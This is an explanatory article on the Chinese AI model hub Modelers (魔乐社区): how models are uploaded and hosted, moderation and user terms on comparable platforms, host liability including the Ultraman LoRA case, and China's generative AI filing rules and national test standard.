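# Modelers (魔乐社区): content rules and compliance with Chinese AI regulation

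## What Modelers hosts and who runs it

Modelers (魔乐社区, modelers.cn) is a Chinese website where developers publish AI models and datasets, download other people's, and try models out on the site's computers. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), the cloud-computing company of state-owned China Telecom, launched it jointly with Huawei and was presenting it in public by September 2024. Its tools and tutorials centre on Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips, which Chinese firms use in place of Nvidia's. Modelers offers people who work with Ascend hardware much the same functions as the American site Hugging Face, the best-known site of this type.

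A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable machine can run the model without its maker's involvement, and can also train it further to change its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under whatever licence. A model hub is a website where users upload, describe and download models and datasets. Hugging Face says its hub has more than 500,000 public datasets. It also lets organisations and individuals keep datasets private, for instance to comply with a licence.

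Modelers calls a hosted demo a 体验空间, or "space". It is a page where visitors can use a model running on the platform's computers. GitCode, another Chinese platform for developers, has a similar feature called *Space*. The user picks a server and a software image, and the application appears on the user's personal or team page.

According to the *Modelers Contribution Guidelines* for MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework for training models, a developer who retrains a model that MindSpore's model library already supports needs to upload only the weights and a configuration file. Developers add program code only if they have changed the model's structure. A retrained model can therefore have the same list of files as the original but behave quite differently.

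### Origin, purpose and operator

Li Baolong (李宝龙), a Tianyi Cloud product expert who heads the Modelers community, explained its purpose at an open-source conference in Beijing in September 2024. According to 天翼云 (2024), he said Chinese AI developers struggled with a shortage of usable Chinese-language resources, tools that required too much expertise, and the difficulty of making money from working applications. Modelers would gather models and data in one place, provide tools for the whole development process, and let developers move their applications to commercial platforms with one click. Hosting and displaying models would be free. By then, the site hosted mainstream open models and had been the first to release an Ascend version of Open-Sora, a video generator.

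China Telecom presumably had its own interest in better software for Ascend. It trained its TeleChat3 models on Ascend 910B chips with MindSpore, and the largest has 105 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*.

Chinese law places a host's duties on the company that operates the site, which may not be the one that launched it. Public evidence suggests that Tianyi Cloud operates Modelers, but does not prove it. Li works there. Its legal entity, Tianyi Cloud Technology Co., Ltd. (天翼云科技有限公司), ran an AI contest for universities that China Telecom and Huawei organised in 2024, and 天翼云 (2024) presented Modelers that November as the contest's platform. The company also has close ties to its parent. Its chairman, Hu Zhiqiang (胡志强), was also assistant to the general manager of China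 Telecom Group, as 天翼云 (2024) noted in December. None of this evidence is an explicit statement that Tianyi Cloud Technology operates modelers.cn.

Modelers describes itself in a February 2026 post, *魔乐社区上线Qwen3.5全家桶!基于vLLM Ascend的昇腾部署教程已就位*, as a neutral, public-interest community that the whole industry builds and operates together through a council. The description doesn't name a company. A council may well set policy, but every website in mainland China also needs a named holder for its ICP filing, an entry in a register at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That entry would be the natural place to find out who runs Modelers. Tianyi Cloud Technology is the obvious candidate, given staffing and history, but Huawei or a jointly owned body is also possible.

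Dated counts of Modelers' catalogue are hard to find. In 2024, 天翼云 described a plan to support more than 7,000 datasets through a partnership with OpenDataLab, a Chinese data platform, but the plan did not cover models. For comparison, Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation founded ModelScope (魔搭社区), a rival with a confusingly similar Chinese name, in 2022. *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026) cites ModelScope's own figures of over 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and more than 25 million users.

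The two sites compete, but their catalogues overlap. When Alibaba released more sizes of its open-weight Qwen3.5 model in February 2026, Modelers immediately published the weights, along with instructions for running them on Ascend. The post announcing this asks users to raise any problems, including compliance problems, in the model's repository, where the developers will answer.

### One model's path through the platform

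Modelers hosts models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that accepts images as well as text. In 天翼云's *大模型推理适配实战* (2026), a tutorial on Tianyi Cloud's developer site, a user downloads this model from Modelers, runs it there, and uploads it again under a personal account. Modelers' *Model Sharing*, part of the documentation for version 1.0.0 of the platform's openMind Library, gives the official uploading steps.

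The uploader registers an account and creates an access token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password. The token needs write permission, and Modelers displays it only once. The uploader then creates a repository, a folder with a record of every change, through a form on the website or with a line of code. Modelers automatically adds a model card, a text file where the owner can write and edit a description of what the model does and where it falls short.

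The uploader also chooses the licence. *Create model repo*, from the comparable Chinese hub OpenCSG, describes a creation page with fields for the licence and for public or private status. On Modelers, the tutorial's author found a licence field when setting up a space, advised readers to pick whatever they liked, and chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence common in open-source software. This was a user's advice about a space, not platform policy, but it suggests that the field accepts any licence on the list, whether or not it matches the terms set by the model's maker.

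Modelers documents three ways to get the files into the repository:

- The openMind Hub Client, a small program, copies a whole folder from the user's computer with a single command.
- Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, does the same with an extension for files above 100 MB, which weights usually are.
- A function named push_to_hub uploads the model automatically when training ends.

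In the third route, the optional privacy setting defaults to "False", so a developer who turns on automatic upload without changing this setting publishes the model to everyone. The guide includes no step for reviewing an upload before it appears. It is a technical manual, though, so this omission is weak evidence about moderation, and the user agreement is a better place to look.

Downloading a public model apparently requires no account, since Modelers' examples include no token. The commands in the tutorial copy the repository and then fetch the large files. A user who skips the second step may end up with a folder that lacks the weights.

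To run the model on the platform, the tutorial's author created a space, selected an NPU (a processor for neural networks, such as Ascend) and chose a ready-made software image. Modelers then built the environment and started it on an Ascend 910B2. The author opened it with a token, which led to a notebook, a web page for typing and running code. The model then answered questions in a terminal chat window, through a programming interface, and from a script. The requests to the programming interface came from inside the same space, so the tutorial shows private use rather than a public demo. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) also promised public demos at the outset, listing running a model online among the ways for contributors to show it and offering to host applications that developers want to share.

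### Handing over a file and answering a prompt

A hub can offer both downloads and demos, but they involve the platform in very different ways. When someone downloads Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, the platform's servers send a copy of the file without running the model. The model will produce its answers later, on a machine the operator cannot see, perhaps after the new holder has retrained it. Deleting the repository does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

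When a visitor types a question into a public demo, the platform's own chips compute the reply. The operator can log the exchange, filter the question or the answer, and end access to the demo by taking the page down. The notebook in the tutorial is an intermediate case, because the platform's chips generate the text but only the person who started the notebook reads it.

How Chinese law applies depends on this difference. The main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. That describes a public demo well but a download poorly, since the user receives a file and the content is generated later, somewhere else. It is less clear whether a private notebook fits the description. Separate rules on what websites may host apply to the file and its model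 card whether or not the model runs on the platform.

### Links to other hubs

The openMind Hub Client also works with sites other than Modelers. *Interconnection with Third-party Communities*, part of Modelers' documentation for version 0.9 of the client, lists three Chinese platforms and Hugging Face. Later versions may differ.

| Platform | Create a repository | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
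| Modelers (default) | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenI | yes | yes | yes |
| GitCode | not listed | yes | yes |
| Gitee AI | no | no | yes |
| Hugging Face | yes | yes | yes |

One line of code redirects the client to Hugging Face, an American site, and the usual upload and download commands then go there. The files pass through the user's own computer. In one example from the documentation, a user downloads a small language model, t5_small, from Modelers to a local folder and then uploads that folder to OpenI. Moving a model from Hugging Face to Modelers would likewise take a download and an upload, plus a repository on Modelers to receive it.

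The link is thus a convenience for individual users. The official software makes it easy for a user to bring in a foreign model, and the user can decide to do so alone. The link is not evidence that Modelers copies Hugging Face's catalogue or that the two companies have any agreement. Some information can be lost between hubs, because the client does not support the description and licence fields when it creates a repository on Hugging Face, and the user has to add both by hand.

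### The regulator and the order of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI services. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission, and its provincial branches do much of the daily work. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), the branches pass companies' filings for large models to the national CAC, which publishes the successful ones. The rules the CAC enforces differ in rank. Laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and rank below only the constitution. Next are administrative regulations, such as the 2024 regulations on network data security, which are issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Below these are departmental measures, which ministries and agencies such as the CAC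 issue. They can add detail to higher rules but may not contradict them. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, have this rank, although they are the most specific binding text on generative AI services. Technical standards rank lowest. Most of them are formally voluntary, but companies take a risk by ignoring them because regulators use them to decide whether a service meets the broader wording of the measures.

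## The user agreement, content moderation and the duties of a host

A Chinese platform passes many of its legal duties on to users through its user agreement. Modelers' user agreement, privacy policy and community rules were not available for review, so their date, bans, licence terms and appeal procedure remain unknown. The site's technical documentation adds little beyond a rule that user and repository names may contain letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. This rule does not screen what a name means.

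Comparable documents show what Chinese operators tend to ask of uploaders, though not what Modelers asks. The closest are from Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), OpenCSG and GitCode. Tianyi Cloud's general privacy policy is less useful because the August 2021 version covers only the company's own cloud portal (ctyun.cn, the mobile version and the app) and does not list modelers.cn.

### Terms on comparable platforms

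In July 2024 天翼云 issued terms for a service where customers share software images (ready-made packages of programs and files). The terms count models, algorithms and datasets as user content, so they resemble rules for a model hub. Users may not upload or spread political propaganda or news that breaks state rules, material touching on national security, pornography, "feudal superstition", or content that violates policy on ethnic groups and religion, nor may they try to get a model to generate such material. The terms also prohibit content involving gambling, unlicensed game servers and cheating software for games.

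The October 2024 terms for Xirang Research Assistant (息壤-科研助手), a Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) service for training and running models, come with a more political list. Tianyi Cloud has customers accept a pledge with "nine bans" that closely follow a list in China's 2000 rules for internet services. The pledge adds six bans that are not on that list. One forbids publicly expressing views contrary to decisions of the Party's central leadership, and another forbids feigned compliance with its policies. The wording resembles the Communist Party's disciplinary rules for its members, but the pledge applies to every customer.

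OpenCSG's terms come from the Beijing company OpenTrans. Its undated *User Agreement* requires people who upload a model to vouch for both the model and its training data.

| | 天翼云, image sharing | OpenTrans, OpenCSG |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader vouches for | ownership of the content, or permission to use it | permission for the model and its training data; true details of ownership and licence |
| Licence to the platform | worldwide, irrevocable, free of charge | the same, and permanent |
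| Sanctions | deletion; suspension or termination, in some cases without notice | from a warning to closure of the account, with the outcome made public |
| Changes to the terms | 15 days' notice of major changes | effective on publication |

The promise about training data is hard to keep. Someone who retrains a Qwen model can vouch for the examples they added but has no practical way to check everything Alibaba used to train the original.

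Licences can also conflict. By default, anyone who shares a model under the image-sharing terms of Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) gives every user a permanent, irrevocable right to copy, alter and redistribute it. The same terms let uploaders attach a custom licence that binds whoever downloads the model. Tianyi Cloud reserves the right to suspend downloaders who breach a custom licence, but it does not specify which terms prevail if that licence is narrower than the default grant. Whichever prevails, an uploader who reposts another developer's model cannot grant rights that the developer withheld.

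Both companies keep the power to remove content while disclaiming responsibility for it. 天翼云 calls itself a neutral provider of open-source services that cannot fully guarantee the safety or compliance of other people's models. It requires the creator of a shared image that uses generative AI to meet the legal duties of a service provider, including those in the Interim Measures. OpenTrans places similar duties on people who upload models for deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, pictures, sound or video by algorithm. Such clauses help a platform recover its losses from a user, but they do not bind the regulator or a copyright owner who never agreed to them.

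Parts of these documents look like templates. The two companies ask complainants to sign nearly identical declarations. 天翼云 gives a Beijing address for its legal entity, but under the image-sharing terms, disputes go to a district court in Hangzhou. In the pledge for research customers, 天翼云 reserves the right to cut off service once monthly complaints reach a certain number, but the number is left blank. Modelers' agreement may well use the same stock clauses, but that is a guess.

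### Moderation from upload to removal

A platform can moderate content by checking user names, repository names and model cards against a list of banned words, and by scanning the pictures in model cards with software that recognises nudity or political symbols. Modelers does not say in its upload guide whether it does any of this.

GitCode publishes some of its checks, which cover quality, not legality. Under the rules in GitCode's *AI Community*, a model becomes a private draft if its model card has fewer than 200 characters or is still the default template, if its name is just "test", or if its large files are missing. Drafts disappear from lists and search results. The owner can appeal to customer service online or by phone, giving the model's name and the reasons it should be public. Modelers' upload guide mentions no penalty for leaving the automatic model card unedited.

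The files need different checks. A virus scanner can look for malicious code, which matters because some model formats can run code on the computer that opens them. Modelers' examples of large files include .pkl and .pt files, which developers usually create with pickle, a Python format with this weakness. The examples also include .safetensors, a newer format that holds only numbers and a short description of them. A platform can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with the hashes of files it has already removed. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so this method catches only exact copies.

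Scanning text or files does not show what a model will generate. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 6 gigabytes of numbers, with no sentences to search. It computes its answers from these numbers and the user's prompt, often with some randomness in the choice of each word. To find out how a model responds, someone has to run it on many prompts and classify the replies. This takes computing time for every upload, and the model may still behave differently on prompts that weren't tested. Datasets are easier to check because a filter can scan their text and pictures directly.

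Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) reserves the right to review what customers enter into the research assistant and what the models produce, but describes this review as a formal check based on an ordinary person's knowledge. It also warns that the platform and its models cannot identify potential risks or ethical problems in customers' uploads. Customers who ask for a lower review threshold bear the consequences.

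Platforms rely partly on user reports to moderate content after publication. OpenTrans lets anyone report a violation by email or through its WeChat account, and promises to tell them the outcome. Once it confirms a violation, it can delete the content and penalise the account. If the user has broken the law, it keeps the relevant information and reports the case to the authorities. Modelers' invitation to report compliance problems with Qwen3.5 applied only to that release.

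According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adds a description. The site then opens a public discussion of the complaint. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead. A public discussion is better suited to a dispute over a licence or a broken model than to illegal content, since it can draw attention to the file, and a host in China must act on such content whatever the participants conclude.

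### Banned content and real names

The "nine bans" come from the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which the State Council issued in 2000. The measures prohibit content that opposes the constitution's basic principles, endangers national security or harms the nation's honour. They also ban incitement of ethnic hatred, cult content, rumours that disturb public order, pornography, incitement to crime, and defamation. The ninth category is anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. Because these terms are broad, platforms must judge many cases themselves, and they usually face less risk from removing too much than from removing too little.

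Under the Cybersecurity Law, a host that discovers prohibited content from a user must immediately stop transmitting it, take steps such as deleting it, and prevent it from spreading. The host must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 kept this duty and raised the penalties. The maximum fine for a company that neglects it is now 10 million yuan, up from 500,000 yuan, and applies when the consequences are especially serious. Authorities can also suspend the business or close the website. 天翼云 agrees in its general service agreement of November 2021 to suspend or end a service at the government's request, and accepts no liability for doing so.

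CAC rules on online content, in force since March 2020, require platforms to review what users publish, patrol their own pages and provide an easy way to complain. This leaves a host less room to wait for complaints than the word "discovers" might suggest. The rules clearly cover names, model cards, comments and pictures on a model hub. Whether they cover weights is less clear, because the rules concern information and a reader could not recognise anything in the file as prohibited. That argument would be weak for a host that had learned from reports what a model produces, but the wording of the rules does not settle the question.

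The Cybersecurity Law also requires services that let users publish information to collect users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who withholds theirs. Sites often do this through a mobile phone number, since Chinese phone companies register SIM cards under real names. OpenTrans offers login codes by text message and may require further proof of identity for some functions. 天翼云 requires customers to use its cloud services under the identity it has verified. The legal duty applies to publishing, which would explain why Modelers requires an account to upload but apparently not to download public models.

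### Datasets and user records

Identity checks leave the host with personal data, such as phone numbers and records of who uploaded what. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. But the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows companies to collect only the personal data they need and requires them to delete it once the purpose has ended, unless another law sets a longer period.

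The same law applies to hosted datasets that contain information about identifiable people. Someone who uploads a collection of face photographs needs a legal ground for publishing them. If the collection serves to recognise people, the data counts as sensitive, and an uploader who relies on consent must obtain it separately. The law allows reasonable use of information that is already public, such as photographs on public web pages, but the people concerned can object, and any use with a major effect on them requires their consent. These duties fall mainly on the uploader, who decides what to publish and why. A host that selects or repackages the data for its own purposes takes on similar duties.

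The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, protects data according to its importance to the country, whether or not it concerns individuals. It sets stricter rules for "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. Detailed geographic data is a plausible example on a model hub. CAC guidance treats data stored in China as exported when people abroad can download it, so an uploader could export a dataset by making it public. Exports of important data, and of personal information above certain volumes, need a CAC security assessment. 天翼云 states in its terms that its image-sharing service is intended for users in mainland China, but this does not prevent downloads from abroad.

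The State Council's network data regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, require platforms to set out in their rules or contracts the data-security duties of third parties that offer products or services through them. Platforms must also press these third parties to comply. It is debatable whether an individual who uploads one dataset counts as such a third party. Companies that publish models or run applications on a hub fit the description better, which gives the operator a legal reason to write detailed duties into its terms.

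### Notice and takedown

The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, governs private disputes over uploads. Someone who believes a user has infringed their rights sends the host a notice with preliminary evidence and their true identity. The host must promptly forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as removing the content, depending on the evidence and the type of service. A host that fails to do so in time becomes jointly liable with the user for the additional harm.

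The user can answer with a declaration, supported by preliminary evidence, that there was no infringement. The host forwards this to the complainant and tells them that they can complain to the authorities or sue. If the host does not learn within a reasonable time that the complainant has done either, it must promptly lift the measures. A complainant whose mistaken notice causes harm is liable for it.

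Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) and OpenTrans follow this procedure closely. Tianyi Cloud asks complainants for identity documents, proof of their rights, the location of the content, an explanation of the infringement and a signed statement that the notice is true. An accused user must supply much the same to have the content restored. OpenTrans has nearly the same requirements. Both promise to handle counter-notices promptly but give no deadline.

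Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a host is jointly liable with the user if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did not take necessary measures, even if nobody sent it a notice. For a hub with thousands of models, liability depends heavily on what it "should have known".

### The Ultraman case

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied that test to a platform for sharing AI models in 2024. A Shanghai company with Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had sued the operator of an image-generation site. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models on them and shared those models. Other users could then combine an add-on with the site's base model to make new pictures of the character.

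The add-ons were LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. Training a LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and produces a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. A W of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at a "rank", or width, of 8 have 65,536 between them. A small LoRA file can make a general image model draw one character consistently.

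The court found that the operator had not infringed copyright directly, since users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons, but held it liable for contributing to their infringement. Ultraman is famous, and visitors could easily see infringing pictures and models on the site. The operator made money from the service, and the add-ons let users reliably produce pictures of the character. In the court's view, the operator should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The court ordered it to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, including the plaintiff's reasonable costs, but rejected a separate claim of unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on appeal in December 2024.

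Modelers would face a similar argument if it promoted an Ultraman LoRA on its front page and let visitors try it in a space. Calling itself a neutral host would be a weak defence, because the Hangzhou court looked at what the operator displayed and earned. Modelers would be harder to hold liable for a LoRA that it offered only as a download, in a repository it had never promoted. Free hosting would weaken the argument that Modelers profited, although it would still have to act on a valid notice. Chinese courts generally don't have to follow one another's judgments, so another court could weigh these facts differently. A simple name filter would reduce the risk, since many uploaders put the character's name in the title, but it would miss a LoRA with an unrelated name and no sample pictures.

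## When China's generative AI rules and filings apply to a model hub

In the Ultraman case, the Hangzhou court classed the operator as a provider of a generative AI service rather than only a host, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. It found that the operator had broken both the Interim Measures and the rules on deep synthesis. A provider is responsible for what a model generates, while a host is responsible mainly for what its users post. Modelers could be a provider on some of its pages and only a host on others.

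### What makes someone a provider

Article 22 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer content-generation services to the public, including through a programming interface. It separately defines the technology as models and related techniques, so a model is something a provider uses to offer a service, not the service itself.

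Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. It has no separate exemption for open-source models. The April 2023 draft named research and development in its statement of scope, but the final version dropped those words, according to Han Kun's comparison of the two texts (2023). In *平衡与发展* (2023), Duan Zhichao (段志超) and two other lawyers at the same Beijing firm wrote that the new wording greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model. It also reassured companies that used generative AI only for internal work.

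Providers have duties that run from training to handling complaints. Article 4 requires them to keep their services from generating prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and to take steps against discrimination when they choose data and design models. Under Article 7, they must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Article 9 makes them legally responsible as producers of the content and requires a service agreement with registered users. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it), and report to the authorities.

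Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but only for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. The draft would have required a security assessment of every provider that served the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Under CAC rules from 2018, services with such influence include forums, chat rooms, short video, information sharing and any other channel for public expression. A public chatbot easily fits this description, but the operator of a demo that only sharpens old photographs could reasonably argue that the demo does not.

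### Demos, paid access and downloads

A hosted demo open to everyone is clearly a generative AI service, but its provider is harder to identify. The user who built the space may be a provider, because the definition includes individuals, but Modelers supplies the chips and the page and can shut the demo down. According to Just Security, the Hangzhou court relied on the fact that the operator made profits, served end users directly and had tailored an open-source model to particular uses. Modelers would find it hard to deny being a provider of a demo that it built and promoted itself. The answer is less clear for a space that a user built and Modelers hosts for free, and both the user and Modelers could be responsible.

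The rules also cover selling access through a programming interface, since Article 22 names it. The seller runs the model and returns the output, even if the customer's own software displays it. Coverage still depends on whether the customers are "the public". An interface that any developer can sign up for probably meets that test. The argument for exemption is stronger when a single company buys access for internal work, although a customer who builds a public chatbot on the interface becomes a provider too. This is hypothetical for Modelers, since the tutorial's author used an interface only privately.

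It is unclear whether the rules cover offering model weights for download. Their wording suggests they do not, because whoever downloads the weights generates the content. A provider's duties to stop generation and correct the model are also hard to apply after the weights have been downloaded. The research exemption supports the same reading, since developers often download weights to study or adapt them.

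The argument for treating the hub as a provider starts from Article 22, which adds "and other means" after "programmable interfaces". A regulator could argue that a ready-to-run package, with instructions and a one-click installer, gives the public a generation service in practice. The rules exist to control what the public can generate, and a download can defeat that purpose as easily as an unfiltered chatbot. A model that runs on the user's own device is not automatically outside the rules either. The national safety standard has requirements for such services, and the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reported in its July *人工智能月刊* that seven generative AI services on mobile phones had completed filing.

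Unlike a hub that distributes only model weights, the provider of a phone service still has some control after installation. Under the standard, it activates the service through an official channel, sends security updates when the phone is online and keeps safety logs. On the current wording, a site that only distributes weights is probably not a provider, but it still has all the duties of a host.

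No known decision by the CAC or another Chinese regulator settles the point. The Hangzhou ruling came from a court and concerned a site that also ran models. Regulators have acted against open-source hosts on other grounds. In a campaign that began in April 2026, they took down nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, according to Xinhua (2026), which did not identify the datasets or the sites. China Policy, a research consultancy, writes that hosts can face penalties in these campaigns for failing to verify users, prepare for emergencies or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. Those are duties of a host, so regulators can enforce them without finding that the host is a provider.

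### Proposals for open-source models

Chinese lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how much relief open-source developers should get. Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇), who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argues that open models should face lighter rules than closed ones. According to China Policy's summary of his position, outside developers help find flaws in open models, and the law should divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users according to risk. Alibaba publishes many open-weight models and would benefit from this approach, but the division he proposes would answer the question the Interim Measures leave open for hubs.

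In *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), Zhang Huibin (张惠彬) and Xu Lei (许蕾) caution against treating model weights like ordinary open-source code. Weights encode probabilities instead of explicit instructions, and the licences for many open-weight models depart from traditional open-source principles. An exemption designed for software might therefore cover too much or too little. Zhang and Xu still favour open weights as shared infrastructure, supported by law and the governance of developer communities.

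Others would make the rules depend on a model's capabilities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing (陈兵) of Nankai University presented in May 2026 at a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Basic open-source technology would require a filing, frontier technology would require a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li (黄丽), another scholar, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

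By contrast, the 2024 version of an expert draft of a future AI law, led by Zhou Hui (周辉) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would reduce or waive liability for suppliers of free open-source AI if they had suitable compliance systems. None of these proposals is in force. The authorities have tolerated open releases so far, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. That tolerance is evidence of current policy, but it gives a hub no legal protection if the policy changes.

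### Suppliers of models under the deep synthesis rules

A hub that is not covered by the Interim Measures may still fall under China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. These rules apply to providers and their "technical supporters", meaning organisations and individuals that give technical support to a deep synthesis service. A company that supplies a voice-cloning model to an app is a technical supporter even if it never deals with the app's users.

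Technical supporters must keep training data secure, follow the rules on personal information and regularly review their algorithms. If they offer a function for editing faces or voices, they must prompt users to tell the people concerned and obtain their separate consent. Article 15 also requires providers and supporters to carry out a security assessment if they supply tools for generating or editing faces, voices, or objects and scenes that may affect national security or the public interest. The official Chinese text lists models among these tools. Supporters must cooperate with inspections, and regulators can require them to suspend services that pose a serious risk.

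Article 19 extends algorithm filing to technical supporters. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Han Kun, 2026) interprets the duty as applying to both service providers and technical supporters when they have public-opinion or mobilisation attributes. This gives a developer who publishes a face-swapping model on Modelers more reason for concern than the Interim Measures do. But the definition of a technical supporter refers to support for a service, and a model file that nobody has yet built into a service is hard to fit within it. If the duty does apply, it falls most naturally on the developer. A hub that also adapts the model, or helps a customer run it, looks more like a technical supporter itself.

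Article 13 requires app stores and other platforms that distribute applications to check the assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps. A finished app in a public space may count as an application, though model weights do not. Huawei, Modelers' co-founder, added a special check of generative AI filings and labels to its own app store during the 2026 campaign, Xinhua reported. A similar check before a space goes public would be a sensible precaution for Modelers, whether or not Article 13 strictly requires it.

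### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions an algorithm filing and a security assessment, but not the "large-model filing" that Chinese companies talk about. Regulators developed that procedure to carry out the assessment. A public chatbot usually needs both filings, while an application that uses someone else's filed model may need only registration.

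| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | provider with public influence, or its technical supporter | provider of a public service with such influence | provider of an application that directly calls a filed model |
| Where | the CAC's online system | provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | local CAC office |
| Main documents | report on safety responsibilities, algorithm self-assessment, text for publication | application form, safety self-assessment, service agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | application form, details of the filed model and of how the application uses it; local rules vary |
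| Tests | review of the documents | applicant's safety tests, then official review and testing | lighter local review |
| Result | number in the algorithm register | number in the list of filed services | number in a local list |

The model filing comes before public launch, while a provider submits the algorithm filing within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC then has 30 working days to process the algorithm filing if the documents are complete. Neither filing number is an official endorsement of the service.

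The distinction between filing and registration is hard to apply to a hub. A space that sends each question to Alibaba's filed Qwen service calls a filed model. It is less clear whether a space does so when it runs downloaded Qwen weights on Modelers' own chips, because it lacks Alibaba's filters and supervision and someone may have retrained the weights. The local CAC office would have to decide. The more an operator has changed the model, the weaker its case for registration instead of filing.

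It is unconfirmed whether Tianyi Cloud Technology, the likely operator, has an entry for Modelers in any of these registers. A proper check would search both the national lists and the local registration lists for the company's full legal name, the Modelers brand and the names of individual demos. A filing for another China Telecom product, such as a chatbot using TeleChat, would not automatically cover a demo running a different model. A missing entry would not prove a breach, because Modelers may offer no service that needs filing, a user may be the provider of a particular space, or an application may still be under review. Companies that have completed an algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules must show the filing number prominently on their site or app, so the demo pages are another place to look.

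### The tests in the national standard

The tests for model filing come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services with public influence. Huawei Cloud and a China Telecom security company helped draft it, so the groups behind Modelers know its contents well.

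The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

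Testers need three banks of questions and must update them at least once a month:

- The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.
- The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks.
- The third has at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, religion, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

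The third bank keeps developers from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese history at all would do badly on it.

People assess the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the first bank, and software assesses its answers to at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a keyword filter on a demo page does not improve the score.

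Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must repeat the check after collection. For each type of data, such as text or images, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 percent must pass. Software inspects at least 10 percent of the data, of which 98 percent must pass. The standard's definition of training data includes the data used by a model's original maker, so a full assessment is difficult for small developers who retrain an open-weight model.

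In a hypothetical case, a student team retrains a small Chinese chat model and wants to offer it in a public space. The training data passes, 93 percent of the model's answers are free of the listed risks, and it wrongly refuses only six of 300 ordinary questions. But it refuses only 276 of the 300 questions it should refuse (92 percent), and it needs to refuse 285. The model fails because it must meet every output requirement.

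The team then trains the model to be more cautious. It now refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions, but it also refuses 21 ordinary ones, including several about religious customs. That is 7 percent, above the limit of 5, so it fails again. Chance also affects results this close to the threshold, since a rate near 95 percent can easily move by a percentage point or more between samples of 300. The team should not open the demo to the public with these results. The standard does not expressly forbid the team from publishing the weights, because its requirements apply to service providers.

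### Labels, totals and changes in 2026

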